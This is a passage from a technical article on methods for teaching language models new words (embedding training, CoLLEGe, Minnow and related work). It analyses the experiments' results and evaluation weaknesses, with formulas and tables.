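The divergence is 0 if the two lists are identical and grows as they become more different. Suppose "barks" follows "dog" with probability 0.9 and "meows" follows it with probability 0.1, and these probabilities are reversed for "cat". In ten examples, "barks" follows "dax" seven times and "meows" follows it three times. The divergence is 0.15 from the row for "dog" and 1.03 from the row for "cat", so the procedure treats "dax" as a word that behaves like "dog".

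The theorem states that the procedure finds the right token with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of examples *N* satisfies

$$N \ge \frac{8m}{\min(\gamma^2 / \ln^2 c,\; 1)}\, \ln \frac{2mT}{\delta}$$

Here *m* is the number of new tokens and *T* the number of existing ones. The margin γ is the smallest divergence between any two existing rows, and the floor *c* is the smallest probability in the table other than 0. With one new token, 100,000 existing ones, a margin of 1, a floor of 0.01 and a 5% chance of error, ln² *c* is 21.2 and the calculation is

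$$N \ge 8 \times 21.2 \times \ln \frac{200{,}000}{0.05} = 8 \times 21.2 \times 15.2 \approx 2{,}600$$

Vocabulary size matters little because it appears only inside the logarithm. With a million existing tokens, the number rises by only about 390. But halving the margin quadruples the number to about 10,300.

These numbers are sufficient but may be far larger than necessary. With a margin of 1, each example on average multiplies the evidence for the right row over any rival by at least e, or about 2.7. Fifteen typical examples multiply it by about 3 million, which would be enough to pick one row out of 100,000 with a 5% error rate if there were no chance variation.

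The assumptions are also far from real language. A floor of 0.01 means no token can have more than 100 possible successors. The margin would be close to 0 for near-synonyms such as "grey" and "gray", which makes the required number of examples enormous, although confusing the two would do little harm. A second theorem covers new tokens that combine several existing ones. For these, the required number of examples grows roughly in proportion to the number of tokens combined.

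The theory's most important assumption for output use is that existing tokens never lead to the new one, so the model can read the new token but never generates it. The theorem therefore doesn't cover how many examples the model would need to learn when to say the word. The assumption also guarantees that the model's other predictions stay the same. In the 2017 experiment, the new word worsened the model's predictions on general text because the model could produce it.

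Pethkar and colleagues trained an unused token in Llama 3.2 to mean multiplication, with examples such as 20 [token] 26 = 520. After 1,000 examples, training only the token's embedding gave 81.4% correct answers, and fine-tuning the whole model gave 77.2%. The fine-tuned model also multiplied when asked to add, and its accuracy on addition fell from 100% to 0%, while the model with only the embedding trained stayed at 100%. Here, too, the model had to read the new token but not produce it, because the answers were numbers.

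A second experiment did let models predict new tokens. The researchers replaced words in ordinary sentences with 100 invented ones, as in "The fiber in glor helps regulate blood zorp levels", and trained the embeddings of the new tokens in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. With 3,000 training sentences, the loss on new sentences approached the model's loss on the original versions with real words. Like the perplexity measured in 2017, this loss does not separately measure how well the model produces the new words.

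### When one direction is enough

ToolkenGPT (2023) does the reverse and trains only output embeddings. It gives a frozen model one new token for each external tool, such as a calculator function, and trains the token's output embedding so that the model produces the token where the tool would be useful. Software then runs the tool and inserts the result into the text. The model can produce the token without having an input embedding for it because the software, not the model, acts on the token.

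An output-only token is enough in such a system if the token does not stay in the text. If the model later has to explain which tool it used, or read a user's question that contains the token, the token needs an input embedding too.

An input-only token is enough to shorten text that contains known words, because the model can still write a word like "palatable" in pieces. Dobler and colleagues added 5,000 French tokens to a Llama 3 model, training each on up to 100 snippets. The benchmark texts became 21% shorter, and the model's score barely changed, from 72.1 to 72.2. An input-only token is also enough for an instruction, where the user supplies the word and the model only has to act on it.

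A model needs to both read and produce the name of a new disease or product. With an input-only token, it might answer questions about the disease but could not name it from a patient's symptoms. It also could not spell the name in pieces instead, as it can with "palatable", because it never learned when to produce that spelling. The original aim of neologism learning, in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, was that a model might use a new word to tell people something in return, which an input-only token does not allow.

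## A network that generates both vectors from example sentences: CoLLEGe

CoLLEGe (Teehan et al., 2024) uses a separate network to generate both an input and an output embedding for a new word from one or more example sentences. The researchers train this network beforehand on many other words, so adding a new word requires no further training. The language model stays frozen.

### Predicting the vector of a known word

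Hu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Few-Shot Representation Learning for Out-Of-Vocabulary Words*, trained a network of this kind, HiCE, to produce static vectors. They took words that occur more than 16 times in a collection of Wikipedia articles and that already had word2vec vectors, and treated each one as unknown. For each word, they drew a few sentences containing it, hid it, and had the network predict its vector. Training on many of these problems, called episodes, so that a network gets better at learning new words is a form of meta-learning.

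The training maximises the cosine similarity between the predicted vector and the real one:

$$\max_\theta \sum_{w} \sum_{S} \cos\big(F_\theta(S, c_w),\, v_w\big)$$

Here $F_\theta$ is the network with parameters θ, *S* is a random set of sentences containing the word *w*, $c_w$ is the word's spelling and $v_w$ is its real vector. After training, the network produces a vector in a single pass for a word that has none.

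HiCE uses attention within each sentence and then across sentences, so it can give more weight to informative sentences. On the chimeras, the invented words that mix two related things, its vectors had a correlation of 0.38 with people's ratings after two sentences and 0.43 after six, compared with 0.36 and 0.39 for the a la carte method. Vectors learned from plentiful text scored 0.42 and 0.44, so HiCE had little room left to improve on this test.

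Hu and colleagues also tested the vectors as inputs to programs that label names and parts of speech in text, and HiCE again did better than the older methods. But it produces only one vector per word, with no output embedding. Cosine similarity also ignores a vector's length, which affects a language model's logits.

### From sentences to two embeddings

CoLLEGe generates embeddings for the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2. It works as follows:

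1. It replaces the new word in each example sentence with a mask token.
2. RoBERTa-Large, a frozen model that reads text in both directions and has learned to fill in masked words, turns the sentence into one vector per token. An additional transformer layer, which the researchers train, processes these vectors further.
3. CoLLEGe averages the vectors within each sentence and then averages the results across sentences.
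4. Two linear maps convert this average into an input embedding and an output embedding.
5. CoLLEGe adds them as new rows to LLaMA's two tables.

If $h_{i,t}$ is the vector of token *t* in sentence *i*, $n_i$ the length of that sentence and *K* the number of sentences, the calculation is

$$e_i = \frac{1}{n_i} \sum_{t=1}^{n_i} h_{i,t}, \qquad e_{\text{new}} = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{i=1}^{K} e_i, \qquad e_{\text{in}} = A\, e_{\text{new}}, \qquad e_{\text{out}} = B\, e_{\text{new}}$$

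Averaging makes it easy to add a sentence later without storing the old ones. It also means that CoLLEGe encodes each sentence separately, so unlike HiCE, it cannot use one sentence to interpret another.

To train CoLLEGe, Teehan and colleagues took four-sentence passages from the Pile, a large public text collection, and replaced a word in each passage with a new token. CoLLEGe generated the token's embeddings from one other sentence that contained the original word, and LLaMA then had to predict the passage. Training updated only the additional layer and the maps *A* and *B*. It could become unstable if the example sentence used the word in a different sense from the passage or was harder to understand.

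### A loss with four parts

The loss is a plain sum:

$$L = L^{+} + L^{-} + L_{\cos} + L_{\text{mse}}$$

$L^{+}$ is the ordinary next-word loss on the passage containing the new token. In one of the researchers' examples, the new token stands for "beige flag", slang for a harmless but annoying habit, and the passage begins "My beige flag is complaining". Predicting the new token trains its output embedding, and predicting "complaining" trains its input embedding. This resembles the 2017 experiment, except that training adjusts a network that can be used for any word instead of the vectors of one word.

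$L^{-}$ is the same loss on a passage that does not contain the new token, which the researchers call a negative example.

The other two parts make LLaMA imitate its own behaviour with the original word. The researchers run the unmodified model on the original passage and compare the two runs at every position other than the new token's:

$$L_{\cos} = \frac{1}{|M|} \sum_{k \in M} \big(1 - \cos(h_k, h^{*}_{\sigma(k)})\big), \qquad L_{\text{mse}} = \frac{1}{|M|} \sum_{k \in M} \lVert \ell_k - \ell^{*}_{\sigma(k)} \rVert^2$$

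*M* is the set of compared positions, *h* and ℓ are the internal state and the logits with the new token, and the starred versions are the same quantities with the original word. The function σ gives the matching position, which can differ because the original word may have several pieces.

As in Token Distillation, imitation gives the output embedding no target. It can affect that embedding only indirectly, because the input and output embeddings both come from the same average $e_{\text{new}}$. The network learns when to produce the word mainly from $L^{+}$ and $L^{-}$.

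### Why the vectors grew too long

In early experiments without negative examples, CoLLEGe generated vectors much longer than those of LLaMA's own tokens. Teehan and colleagues suspect this happened because every training passage contained the new token, so making the token more probable in general always reduced the training loss.

The toy model from the first section shows how length does this. With the internal state (2, 1) and the output embedding (1, 0.8), the new word had a probability of 0.45. Tripling the embedding to (3, 2.4) raises the word's logit from 2.8 to 8.4 and its probability to more than 0.99, which lowers the loss if the new word is correct. But in a context where the internal state is (0, 1) and the correct word is "apple", the longer vector also raises the new word's probability, from 0.37 to 0.75. Training penalises this only if the training data include such contexts.

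Negative examples supply them, much as replay did in the 2017 experiment. Imitation should also help, because an input embedding that is too long would disturb the internal states at later positions.

The usual random starting values were another cause. They made the initial vectors far too long, so much of the training went into shrinking them. The researchers added a step that standardises $e_{\text{new}}$, and chose starting values for the two maps so that the generated vectors began at about the average length of LLaMA's own embeddings.

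### Filling gaps with new words

Teehan and colleagues tested CoLLEGe on questions from a preparation book for the GRE, an American exam for admission to graduate school. Each question gives a sentence with a gap and several words to choose from. They replaced every option with a new token. GPT-4 wrote example sentences for the tokens, and CoLLEGe generated the embeddings from those sentences. The researchers then put each token into the gap and chose the sentence with the highest probability.

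They also tested slang (see below). The table gives the percentage of correct answers on both tests. "Token tuning" is their version of the 2017 method, with a single training step. The prompted model had the example sentences in its prompt and random vectors for the new token.

| Method | GRE, 1 sentence | GRE, 4 sentences | Slang, 1 tweet | Slang, 4 tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLLEGe | 35.0 | 44.5 | 49.3 | 60.0 |
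| CoLLEGe, with the examples also in the prompt | 34.3 | 33.6 | 56.5 | 69.8 |
| Prompting | 13.9 | 21.8 | 41.0 | 53.8 |
| HiCE | 11.5 | 16.1 | 34.0 | 32.8 |
| Average of surrounding words | 13.6 | 11.4 | 27.0 | 29.0 |
| Token tuning | 6.8 | 6.8 | 32.2 | 34.5 |
| Guessing | 8.1 | 8.1 | 25 | 25 |

LLaMA answered 75% of the GRE questions correctly when they contained the real words instead of new tokens. CoLLEGe's 44.5% is well above guessing but far below that score. Token tuning got three of the 44 questions right in every trial, whichever sentences it received, so a single tuning step on those sentences apparently made no difference to its answers.

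The GRE test is the only one of the three that needs the output embedding. For an option *c*, the score splits into

$$\ln p(\text{sentence}) = \ln p(\text{left}) + \ln p(c \mid \text{left}) + \ln p(\text{right} \mid \text{left}, c)$$

where "left" and "right" are the text before and after the gap. The first term is the same for every option. The second depends on the token's output embedding, and the third mainly on its input embedding.

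Which embedding matters more depends on whether the clues come before or after the gap. In one question, Mary's former classmates are surprised by her ___ behaviour at a reunion, because she was always in trouble at school for her antics. The answer is "reticent", but the decisive clue comes after the gap, so the model must rely mainly on the input embedding to find the right option. In another, a firefighter rushes into a burning house while colleagues, wary of the ___ structure, stay outside. Nearly all the clues come before the gap, so the output embeddings of "precarious" and "tottering" have to match the model's internal state. The published scores combine both kinds of evidence, so they don't show how good the output embeddings are on their own. The test also measures only whether one new token fits better than a few others, not whether LLaMA would ever write it unprompted.

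The test has only 44 questions, so each is worth 2.3 percentage points, and a score of 44.5% has a standard error of about 7.5 points. The ten trials behind each average used different example sentences but the same questions, so they don't reduce this uncertainty. Teehan and colleagues also used the GRE score to choose which stage of training to keep as the final version, which probably makes CoLLEGe's score somewhat too high. Neither problem is likely to explain a lead of about ten questions over prompting, but both matter for smaller differences.

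One such difference concerns the value of the two remedies for overlong vectors:

| Training of CoLLEGe | 1 sentence | 4 sentences | Definition and 4 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full loss | 35.0 | 44.5 | 49.3 |
| No negative examples | 28.9 | 33.6 | 44.1 |
| No imitation | 25.9 | 35.7 | 42.3 |
| Neither | 32.2 | 42.2 | 48.0 |

Teehan and colleagues conclude that negative examples and imitation do little alone but improve performance significantly together. The last row suggests a weaker conclusion. CoLLEGe did almost as well without either remedy as with both, with a gap of only about one question. Given a definition and two or three sentences, it did slightly better without them. Using only one of the two clearly hurt performance.

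This test can hardly show whether negative examples keep the model from overrating new tokens. Every option is a new token, so overrating them all equally wouldn't change their order. A better test would measure how often LLaMA produces the new token in ordinary text, as Lampinen and McClelland did for their method.

### Recognising the meaning of slang

For the slang test, the researchers collected 200 terms, such as "rizz" and "gorpcore", with tweets that use them. They gave LLaMA the embeddings of four terms and the definition of one, then checked which of the four tokens made the definition most probable. Since the model reads the token and then predicts the definition, this test needs only the input embedding.

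CoLLEGe's lead over prompting was smaller here, 8 points after one tweet and 6 after four. But this test is more realistic, because people wrote the example sentences and many of the terms were recent. The GRE answers are words that LLaMA had already learned, so CoLLEGe could succeed by generating a vector close to that of the existing word or a synonym. It was trained to do this, because all its training words were existing ones.

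Also putting the tweets in the prompt raised CoLLEGe's slang score to 69.8%, but adding the example sentences to the prompt lowered its GRE score. Teehan and colleagues suggest that the GRE score dropped because CoLLEGe's training data lacked instructions. That would not explain why adding examples to the prompt helped with slang.

### Scoring definitions

In the third test, which also needs only the input embedding, LLaMA had to complete "The word [token] is defined as". The 954 words came from the dictionary WordNet, and GPT-4 wrote example sentences for them after being instructed not to make the meaning obvious. The table gives averages over one, two and three example sentences.

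| Method | BERTScore | ROUGE-L | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoLLEGe | 84.8 | 17.8 | 1,066 |
| Prompting | 82.5 | 15.5 | 1,032 |
| Average of surrounding words | 80.1 | 11.7 | 967 |
| HiCE | 76.7 | 8.0 | 976 |
| Token tuning | 75.2 | 7.7 | 981 |

ROUGE-L measures how many words a definition shares with the dictionary's, in the same order. If the definitions have *m* and *n* words, and the longest sequence of words that occurs in both has length *s*, the score is

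$$\text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{2s}{m + n}$$

usually multiplied by 100. For "willies", CoLLEGe's embedding led LLaMA to write "a feeling of unease, usually in the stomach, caused by anxiety or fear". Teehan and colleagues call this exactly correct. The dictionary has "feelings of uneasiness", so the only shared word is "of", and the score is 2 / (13 + 3), or 12.5. For "opera company", the model wrote "a person who is skilled in the art of dancing". The dictionary has "a company that produces operas". They share only "a", and the score is 2 / (10 + 5), or 13.3. The wrong definition gets the higher score.

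BERTScore avoids part of this problem by comparing the words' internal vectors in a language model, so "unease" can match "uneasiness". But its scores fall in a narrow range. Token tuning scored 75.2 even though its definitions were often incoherent, so a 2-point difference between readable definitions is hard to interpret. Averages over hundreds of words can still separate a method that produces definitions from one that produces mostly incoherent text.

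A high overlap can also come from memory. *Rapid Word Learning Through Meta In-Context Learning* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested a model that other researchers had trained to write definitions in the style of the Oxford Dictionary. One test sentence, about a red light in a picture, did not contain "accent", the word to define, but the model still produced the dictionary's exact wording, "special importance or significance".

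The Elo ratings come from contests in which GPT-3.5 chose the better of two definitions or declared a tie. Chess uses the same system, in which a lead of *d* points predicts an average result of

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

with a tie counting as half a win. CoLLEGe's lead of 33 points over prompting predicts about 55%, which is close to even. With the example sentences in the prompt for both, the lead grew to 174 points, which predicts 73%. The ratings look unreliable in other places. CoLLEGe's lead of 98 points over averaging predicts only 64%, although averaging often produced repetitions or unrelated words. Either GPT-3.5 judged many of these contests badly or as ties, or the ratings had not settled.

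Newer language models also make mistakes as judges. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o compare example sentences written by two models, and one of the researchers also judged nine of the pairs by hand. The researcher agreed with GPT-4o on seven pairs and called the other two ties, where GPT-4o had picked a winner.

Unlike ROUGE-L, a judge can recognise a correct definition in different words. But it can only grade definitions of words it learned in training, which excludes newer words. Both kinds of score also treat a reasonable inference from a vague sentence as an error. For "acupressure", the only example sentence described a therapist applying it to points on a patient's body to relieve migraines. The model defined it as a substance that heals or soothes a part of the body, which is wrong but fits the sentence.

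### What CoLLEGe gets wrong

In many of its errors, CoLLEGe gets the word's topic right but the details wrong. Given a sentence about a surgeon moving the "omentum" aside, it defined the word as a surgical procedure, when the omentum is a fold of tissue in the abdomen. This may be partly because CoLLEGe averages over every token in a sentence, which mixes information about the word with information about its surroundings.

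When an embedding contains too little information, LLaMA gives one of a few standard definitions. The most frequent is "a person who is not a member of a particular group or class", and another is "a noun". Teehan and colleagues also report that the generated embeddings were not as good as LLaMA's own, even with more example sentences.

### A weak version of prompting

The comparison with prompting is less favourable to CoLLEGe than it looks from the scores, because the prompted model was given a new token with random vectors instead of a pronounceable word such as "dax". LLaMA can still learn something about such a token from the sentences around it, but it has almost no way to produce it, because even copying a token requires a trained output embedding. The pieces of "dax" all have trained output embeddings. Prompting did worst on the GRE test, which is also the test that needs the output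 embedding.

Wang and colleagues repeated the definition test with Llama-3 8B and the nonce word "wug". Without special training, Llama-3 scored 85.8 on BERTScore and 17.8 on ROUGE-L, compared with CoLLEGe's 84.8 and 17.8. Llama-3 is newer and better than LLaMA-2, and the researchers had also corrected errors in the dataset, so the comparison doesn't show how much the nonce word helped.

Both groups also tested the same three specialised definition models, once with a new token and once with "wug". ROUGE-L was higher with "wug" in all six comparisons, by 0.8 to 5.4 points. BERTScore was also higher with "wug" on the Oxford data, but lower on CoLLEGe's. The choice of placeholder seems to matter, though differences in the data may explain part of the change in scores.

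A nonce word has its own disadvantage, because models may already associate it with a meaning from psychology experiments. When "wug" replaced "untrammeled", Llama-3 defined it as "a small, furry animal", probably because the original wug was a birdlike creature in a famous test of children's grammar. The prompted model can therefore do better than even these scores indicate.

### Later networks

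Other networks generate both embeddings from a token's spelling instead of from example sentences. In *Zero-Shot Tokenizer Transfer*, Minixhofer, Ponti and Vulić (2024) trained one that predicts the embeddings of an entire new vocabulary, so that a model can switch to a different tokeniser. Dobler and colleagues point out that such a network is fast to use, since each token takes a single pass, but that training one for every new language model takes a lot of compute. CoLLEGe has the same drawback, because its two maps fit only LLaMA-2's embedding tables.

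Imitation helps more clearly in this setting than in CoLLEGe's GRE test. *Universal Cross-Tokenizer Distillation via Approximate Likelihood Matching* (2025) trained a network like Minixhofer's to reproduce the original model's behaviour instead of just predicting the next token, which raised accuracy on a set of yes-or-no questions from 67.5% to 74.0%.

*Generation with Dynamic Vocabulary* (Liu, Ji and colleagues, 2024) provides better evidence that a model can produce tokens with generated embeddings in free text. Its network turns whole phrases into single tokens and adds the same vector to both of GPT-2's tables. At first the model had trouble telling a phrase from its beginning or from a longer phrase that starts the same way, so the researchers added such phrases to the training as wrong answers. The final system wrote with both ordinary tokens and phrases. People preferred its text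 in 57% of comparisons with the standard GPT-2, and preferred the standard model's text in 21%. However, the researchers had also fine-tuned GPT-2 itself.

*zip2zip* (2025) creates new tokens while the model is running, by merging sequences that recur in the text. Geng, Gentilini and colleagues (2026), in *zip2zip++*, found that its generated embeddings entered the model about 54 times too long. They fixed this by starting each one at the embedding of the token's first piece and training the network to predict only a correction, which is zero at first:

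$$v = e_{\text{first piece}} + f(\text{all pieces})$$

After ten training steps, the loss was about 4 instead of 70 to 100.

Geng and colleagues also used a separate network for each table, because the two embeddings need different information. The tokens "to" and "to be" could come next wherever "to be or" could, so the output embeddings of all three have to match the same internal state. In the trained system, replacing a token's first piece changed its output embedding much more than replacing its last piece, while the input embedding depended on both about equally. Ordinary tokens did not show this pattern, so it may not apply to words like those in CoLLEGe's tests, which rarely share a beginning.

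None of these later networks could learn what "dax" means, because the word's spelling does not contain its meaning. *Concept Tokens* (2026) learns from definitions, but it uses gradient descent to train an input embedding for each concept. Brenden Lake, who co-wrote the CoLLEGe paper, later worked with Wang and colleagues on Minnow, a simpler method that makes no separate vector for each word.

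## Training a model to learn words from its context: Minnow

Minnow, the method that Wang and colleagues introduced in 2025, trains a language model to infer what a hidden word means from a few sentences in the model's context, and then to predict another sentence that uses the word. It uses the same placeholder token for every new word in turn, instead of generating separate vectors for each one as CoLLEGe does.

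### One placeholder for every word

In the researchers' example, the new word is "ski". Minnow replaces it with the placeholder, written here as [word], and joins the sentences into one sequence with a separator token between them:

1. Susie learned to [word] last winter
2. People [word] on tall mountains where there's lots of snow
3. I saw Susie [word] fast down the snowy mountain

The model then trains on the whole sequence by ordinary next-word prediction. If an episode has *K* sentences, $x_1$ to $x_K$, the loss is

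$$L = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} \ln p(x_k \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{k-1})$$

The model predicts the second sentence after one example of the word, the third after two, and so on. A five-sentence episode therefore trains it to learn from one, two, three and four examples. In the next episode, the same placeholder replaces a different word, such as "amulet".

As in CoLLEGe's training, the loss covers both uses of the word. In the third sentence, the model learns output use by predicting the placeholder after "I saw Susie", and input use by predicting "fast down the snowy mountain" after the placeholder.

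Marcus's network could not produce "blicket" because it had never been trained to produce the word in that kind of sentence. Minnow avoids this problem because its placeholder is a correct answer in every episode. One of the two training sets contains about 200,000 sentences for 7,790 hidden words, and all of them train the same output embedding for the placeholder.

That embedding cannot contain the meaning of "ski", because the same embedding is used for "amulet" an episode later. It can only stand for "the word that these sentences are about", so the internal state *h* has to determine whether the word fits. In the toy model from the first section, an output embedding of (1, 0.8) gives the new word a probability of 0.45 if *h* is (2, 1) and 0.11 if *h* is (−1, 0). Study sentences about skiing would have to move the *h* that follows "I saw Susie" towards (2, 1), and sentences about an amulet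 would have to move it towards (−1, 0). The 2017 experiment instead changed the word's own vectors to fit *h*.

Because every new word is replaced by the same placeholder, the model can learn only one at a time. If a prompt explained that a blicket is a boat and a dax is a hat, both words would become the same token. The model also doesn't retain the word after the context ends, because learning it doesn't change the model's weights. It never learns the spelling either, so software has to replace the placeholder in its output with the actual word, such as "ski".

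*Learning Dynamics of Meta-Learning in Small Model Pretraining* (2025) describes a related kind of training in which each episode covers 32 hidden words. The model sees four sentences for each word, then has to choose which of the 32 belongs in a new gap. It therefore practices choosing a word from a list, but not writing a sentence with it.

### Training from scratch on a child's share of language

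Wang and colleagues first trained small models, with about 90 to 100 million parameters, from random starting weights. They used speech to children from the CHILDES archive and a 10-million-word mixture from the BabyLM competition, which includes children's books, conversations and Wikipedia articles. After cleaning, the two training sets had 5.8 and 7.8 million tokens, compared with the roughly 3 to 12 million words a child hears in a year.

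The hidden words were rarer nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs from each collection. Each sentence served as an example of at most one hidden word, and an "unknown" symbol replaced the hidden words everywhere else, so the models could learn them only from those examples. Between these episodes, the models trained on ordinary sentences without the placeholder. This training taught them the rest of the language and, like replay in the 2017 experiment, penalised them for producing the placeholder in text with no new word.

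The researchers set aside a tenth of the hidden words for testing. In each test question, the model gets four of these words, each with four study sentences, and another sentence that uses one of the words. It computes the probability of that sentence after each set of study sentences, and its answer is the set that makes the sentence most probable. The models chose correctly 72% of the time on children's speech and 77% on the BabyLM text, compared with 25% for guessing.

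Llama-3 8B, which had trained on vastly more text, scored 71% and 78% with "dax" in place of the hidden word. But unlike the small models, it had not trained on this task. After the same training, it scored 79% and 87%, which put the small models 7 to 9 points behind. That is a small gap for such a large difference in data.

Ordinary training on the same kind of text doesn't seem to make models faster word learners. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, fitted a model of vocabulary growth to parents' reports on 1,841 children. In this model, the odds that a child of age *t* says a given word are

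$$\frac{P}{1-P} = H\, e^{\xi - \delta} \left(\frac{t}{a_0}\right)^{\kappa}$$

Here ξ is the child's learning efficiency, δ is the word's difficulty, and *H* (a number of waking hours) and $a_0$ (a reference age) are constants. If κ is 1, every exposure counts equally, and doubling the child's age doubles the odds. Frank's estimates of κ were between 10.6 and 13.3. At 10.6, doubling the age multiplies the odds by about 1,500, so later exposures must count far more than early ones.

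For versions of GPT-2 trained on up to 24 million words of speech to children, the corresponding value was about 1. Frank suggests that language models may come to learn words quickly through meta-learning instead of ordinary training. Minnow fits this suggestion, but its tests did not measure whether the models needed fewer sentences per word as training went on.

### Fine-tuning two tokens of Llama-3

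Wang and colleagues trained only the input and output embeddings of two tokens in Llama-3, the placeholder and the separator, and froze the rest of the model. Each embedding in Llama-3 8B has 4,096 numbers, so they trained 16,384 of the model's 8 billion parameters. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the models chose among four and among eight words.

| Text and number of words | Llama-3, word deleted | Llama-3, "dax" | Small model from scratch | Llama-3 with Minnow |
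|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children's speech, 4 words | 58.3 | 71.1 | 72.3 | 79.1 |
| Children's speech, 8 words | 46.5 | 60.0 | 59.8 | 70.4 |
| BabyLM, 4 words | 70.5 | 78.4 | 77.4 | 86.5 |
| BabyLM, 8 words | 60.1 | 69.7 | 67.5 | 80.5 |

Since the layers did not change, this training cannot have taught Llama-3 a new way to infer meanings. It probably gave the model a better signal for using an ability it already had. "Dax" is a poor signal in some sentences. Replacing "skiing" in "Susie goes skiing in the winter" gives "Susie goes dax in the winter", and the missing "-ing" can mislead a model that relies on word endings. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this may have weakened the comparison model, so part of Minnow's gain may come from not using "dax".

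A larger problem, shown in the column for the deleted word, is that the model can choose correctly without learning the word. With the new word removed from every sentence, it still chose correctly 58% of the time on children's speech and 70% on BabyLM. If the study sentences and the test sentence are all about cooking, the model can match them by topic. In CoLLEGe's gap-filling test, the text before the gap counted equally for every option. In Minnow's test, the probability of the text before the new word depends on the study sentences, so study sentences on the right topic raise the score before the word appears.

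On the BabyLM text, "dax" raised Llama-3's score only 8 points above what it could achieve from topic alone, and the trained placeholder raised it 16. These gains are better evidence of word learning than the full scores. The small models have no such comparison, so it is unclear how much of their 72% and 77% scores comes from topic.

### Telling parts of speech apart

A second test removes the shortcut by making the study and test sentences unrelated. In *Testing for Grammatical Category Abstraction in Neural Language Models*, Kim and Smolensky (2021) adapted it from an experiment with infants. They added two new words to BERT, a model that fills gaps in text, with one sentence for each. "A [word] needs two people" shows that the first word is a noun, and "She [word] at the group" shows that the second is a verb. BERT then had to give the noun a higher probability than the verb in "Keep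 everyone else company by sitting in the ___", and the reverse in "The colonel ___ us to a hotel".

This tests whether the model can use the new words in its output, but it tests only grammar, because the model can produce a word of the right category without having learned its meaning. Kim and Smolensky trained only the vectors of the two words. BERT did better than chance on all six pairs of categories, but needed an average of 51 passes over the two sentences, with a very high learning rate.

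Wang and colleagues instead put the study sentence in the context, with no further training. They compared the probability of the whole test sentence after each of the two study sentences, so their version combines input use and output use. The table gives the percentage of correct choices; chance is 50%.

| Pair | BERT, trained vectors | Llama-3, "dax" | Llama-3 with Minnow | Small model, BabyLM |
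|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noun and verb | 88.1 | 71.0 | 86.3 | 93.5 |
| Noun and adjective | 83.1 | 66.0 | 84.0 | 86.2 |
| Noun and adverb | 67.3 | 64.0 | 81.3 | 67.8 |
| Verb and adjective | 87.3 | 70.5 | 92.7 | 95.7 |
| Verb and adverb | 78.7 | 53.0 | 78.8 | 56.7 |
| Adjective and adverb | 71.2 | 61.5 | 72.8 | 62.3 |
| Average | 79.3 | 64.3 | 82.7 | 77.0 |

Minnow raised Llama-3's average score from 64% to 83% after a single example. The small model trained on BabyLM reached 77%, but its small vocabulary turned many words in the test sentences into the "unknown" symbol, which may have made the test easier. The small model trained on children's speech averaged about 67% and scored below chance on verbs and adverbs.

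With "dax", Llama-3 was right on 99% of the sentences that needed the verb but only 43% of those that needed the noun, so it often preferred the verb's study sentence even when the noun was correct. With Minnow, the figures were 98% and 75%. Each pair of categories has only two study sentences, so the whole test depends on 12, and a preference for one of them can shift the score a lot. "Dax" is again at a disadvantage because "She dax at the group" lacks a verb ending.

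Kim and Smolensky caution that a model could pass a test by treating the new word like one familiar noun, without having a general category of nouns. That may be good enough for someone who only wants the model to use the word correctly.

### Writing new sentences

The most direct evidence on whether the model can use a new word comes from having it write. Wang and colleagues gave it four study sentences followed by the separator, and it generated a fifth. They then gave GPT-4o the study sentences, with "dax" as the new word, and had it pick the better continuation, Minnow's or the original Llama-3's, or call a tie.

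Some of the study sentences came from the BabyLM test words. The others came from Lazaridou, Marelli and Baroni's chimera dataset, which has only 33 invented words, such as one for a cross between a cello and a bagpipe.

The researchers tested two versions of Llama-3: the pretrained one, which only continues text, and the instruction-tuned one, which was further trained to follow requests. The table gives Minnow's percentage of wins first and the original model's second. The models always took the most probable next token in the third column and drew at random from the most probable ones in the last.

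| Version of Llama-3 | Study sentences | Most probable token | Random draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | BabyLM | 52 to 32 | 53 to 39 |
| Pretrained | Chimera | 55 to 42 | 42 to 39 |
| Instruction-tuned | BabyLM | 47 to 41 | 47 to 46 |
| Instruction-tuned | Chimera | 36 to 52 | 36 to 52 |

The clearest gain is for the pretrained model on BabyLM, whose test set has 1,979 words. The instruction-tuned model's advantage on the same text nearly disappears with random draws. Chimera has only 33 words, too few to support a conclusion. A result of 55% to 42% there is 18 wins to 14, and the apparent loss of 36% to 52% is 12 wins to 17.

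Every sentence in this fine-tuning contained the placeholder, so the model had learned to include the word somewhere. The test therefore shows whether the model puts the word in a suitable place, but not whether it would produce the word unprompted. For the hidden word "hittites", the study sentences mentioned an early empire and civilisations in what is now Turkey. Minnow's most probable sentence was "the [word] were a people who lived in the area of turkey", which is correct but repeats information from the study sentences.

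When its output was sampled randomly, the model wrote that "[word] alchemists" first popularized the ouroboros, a symbol of a snake eating its own tail. Wang and colleagues point out that the earliest known ouroboros is in an ancient Egyptian text. The model's sentence is false, but it still treats the new word as the name of an ancient people. A factual error like this is weaker evidence against a model's ability to use a new word in its own writing than a grammatical error, such as the original Llama-3's use of the word for "bubbled" as a noun.

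Minnow made grammatical errors too. For "restores", it wrote "the [word] of the [word] of the [word]" without end. Wang and colleagues describe such repetition as a common failure of language models. The repetition could also mean that the placeholder's output embedding scores too highly, as new words did in the 2017 experiment and in early versions of CoLLEGe. The fine-tuning left out the ordinary sentences that could have prevented this, and the researchers do not report how often the model produces the placeholder in normal text.

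The chimeras show that a sentence can be preferred even when it fits the word only loosely. For a cross between an alligator and a rattlesnake, the original model's sentence described a furry creature. One of the researchers preferred Minnow's sentence because an alligator is not furry, although Minnow's sentence gave the animal "a thick, black coat". For a cross between a ladle and a colander, Minnow's sentence described putting chicken in it and covering it with cold water, which suits a pot better than either utensil. The original model did worse on the cross between a cello and a bagpipe, which it described as a small, furry, four-legged creature.

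Llama-3 may also have learned some of the words before the study. Minnow used "vestigial" very well, listing the appendix, the coccyx and the wisdom teeth, none of which the study sentences mentioned, but Llama-3 had probably already learned the word. The small models could not have learned their test words beforehand, but all the generation results come from Llama-3. The chimeras avoid most of this problem because no single existing word fits them, though there are unfortunately few of them. The study also used only text, whereas people learn many words by seeing what they refer to.

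### Tokens with arbitrary vectors

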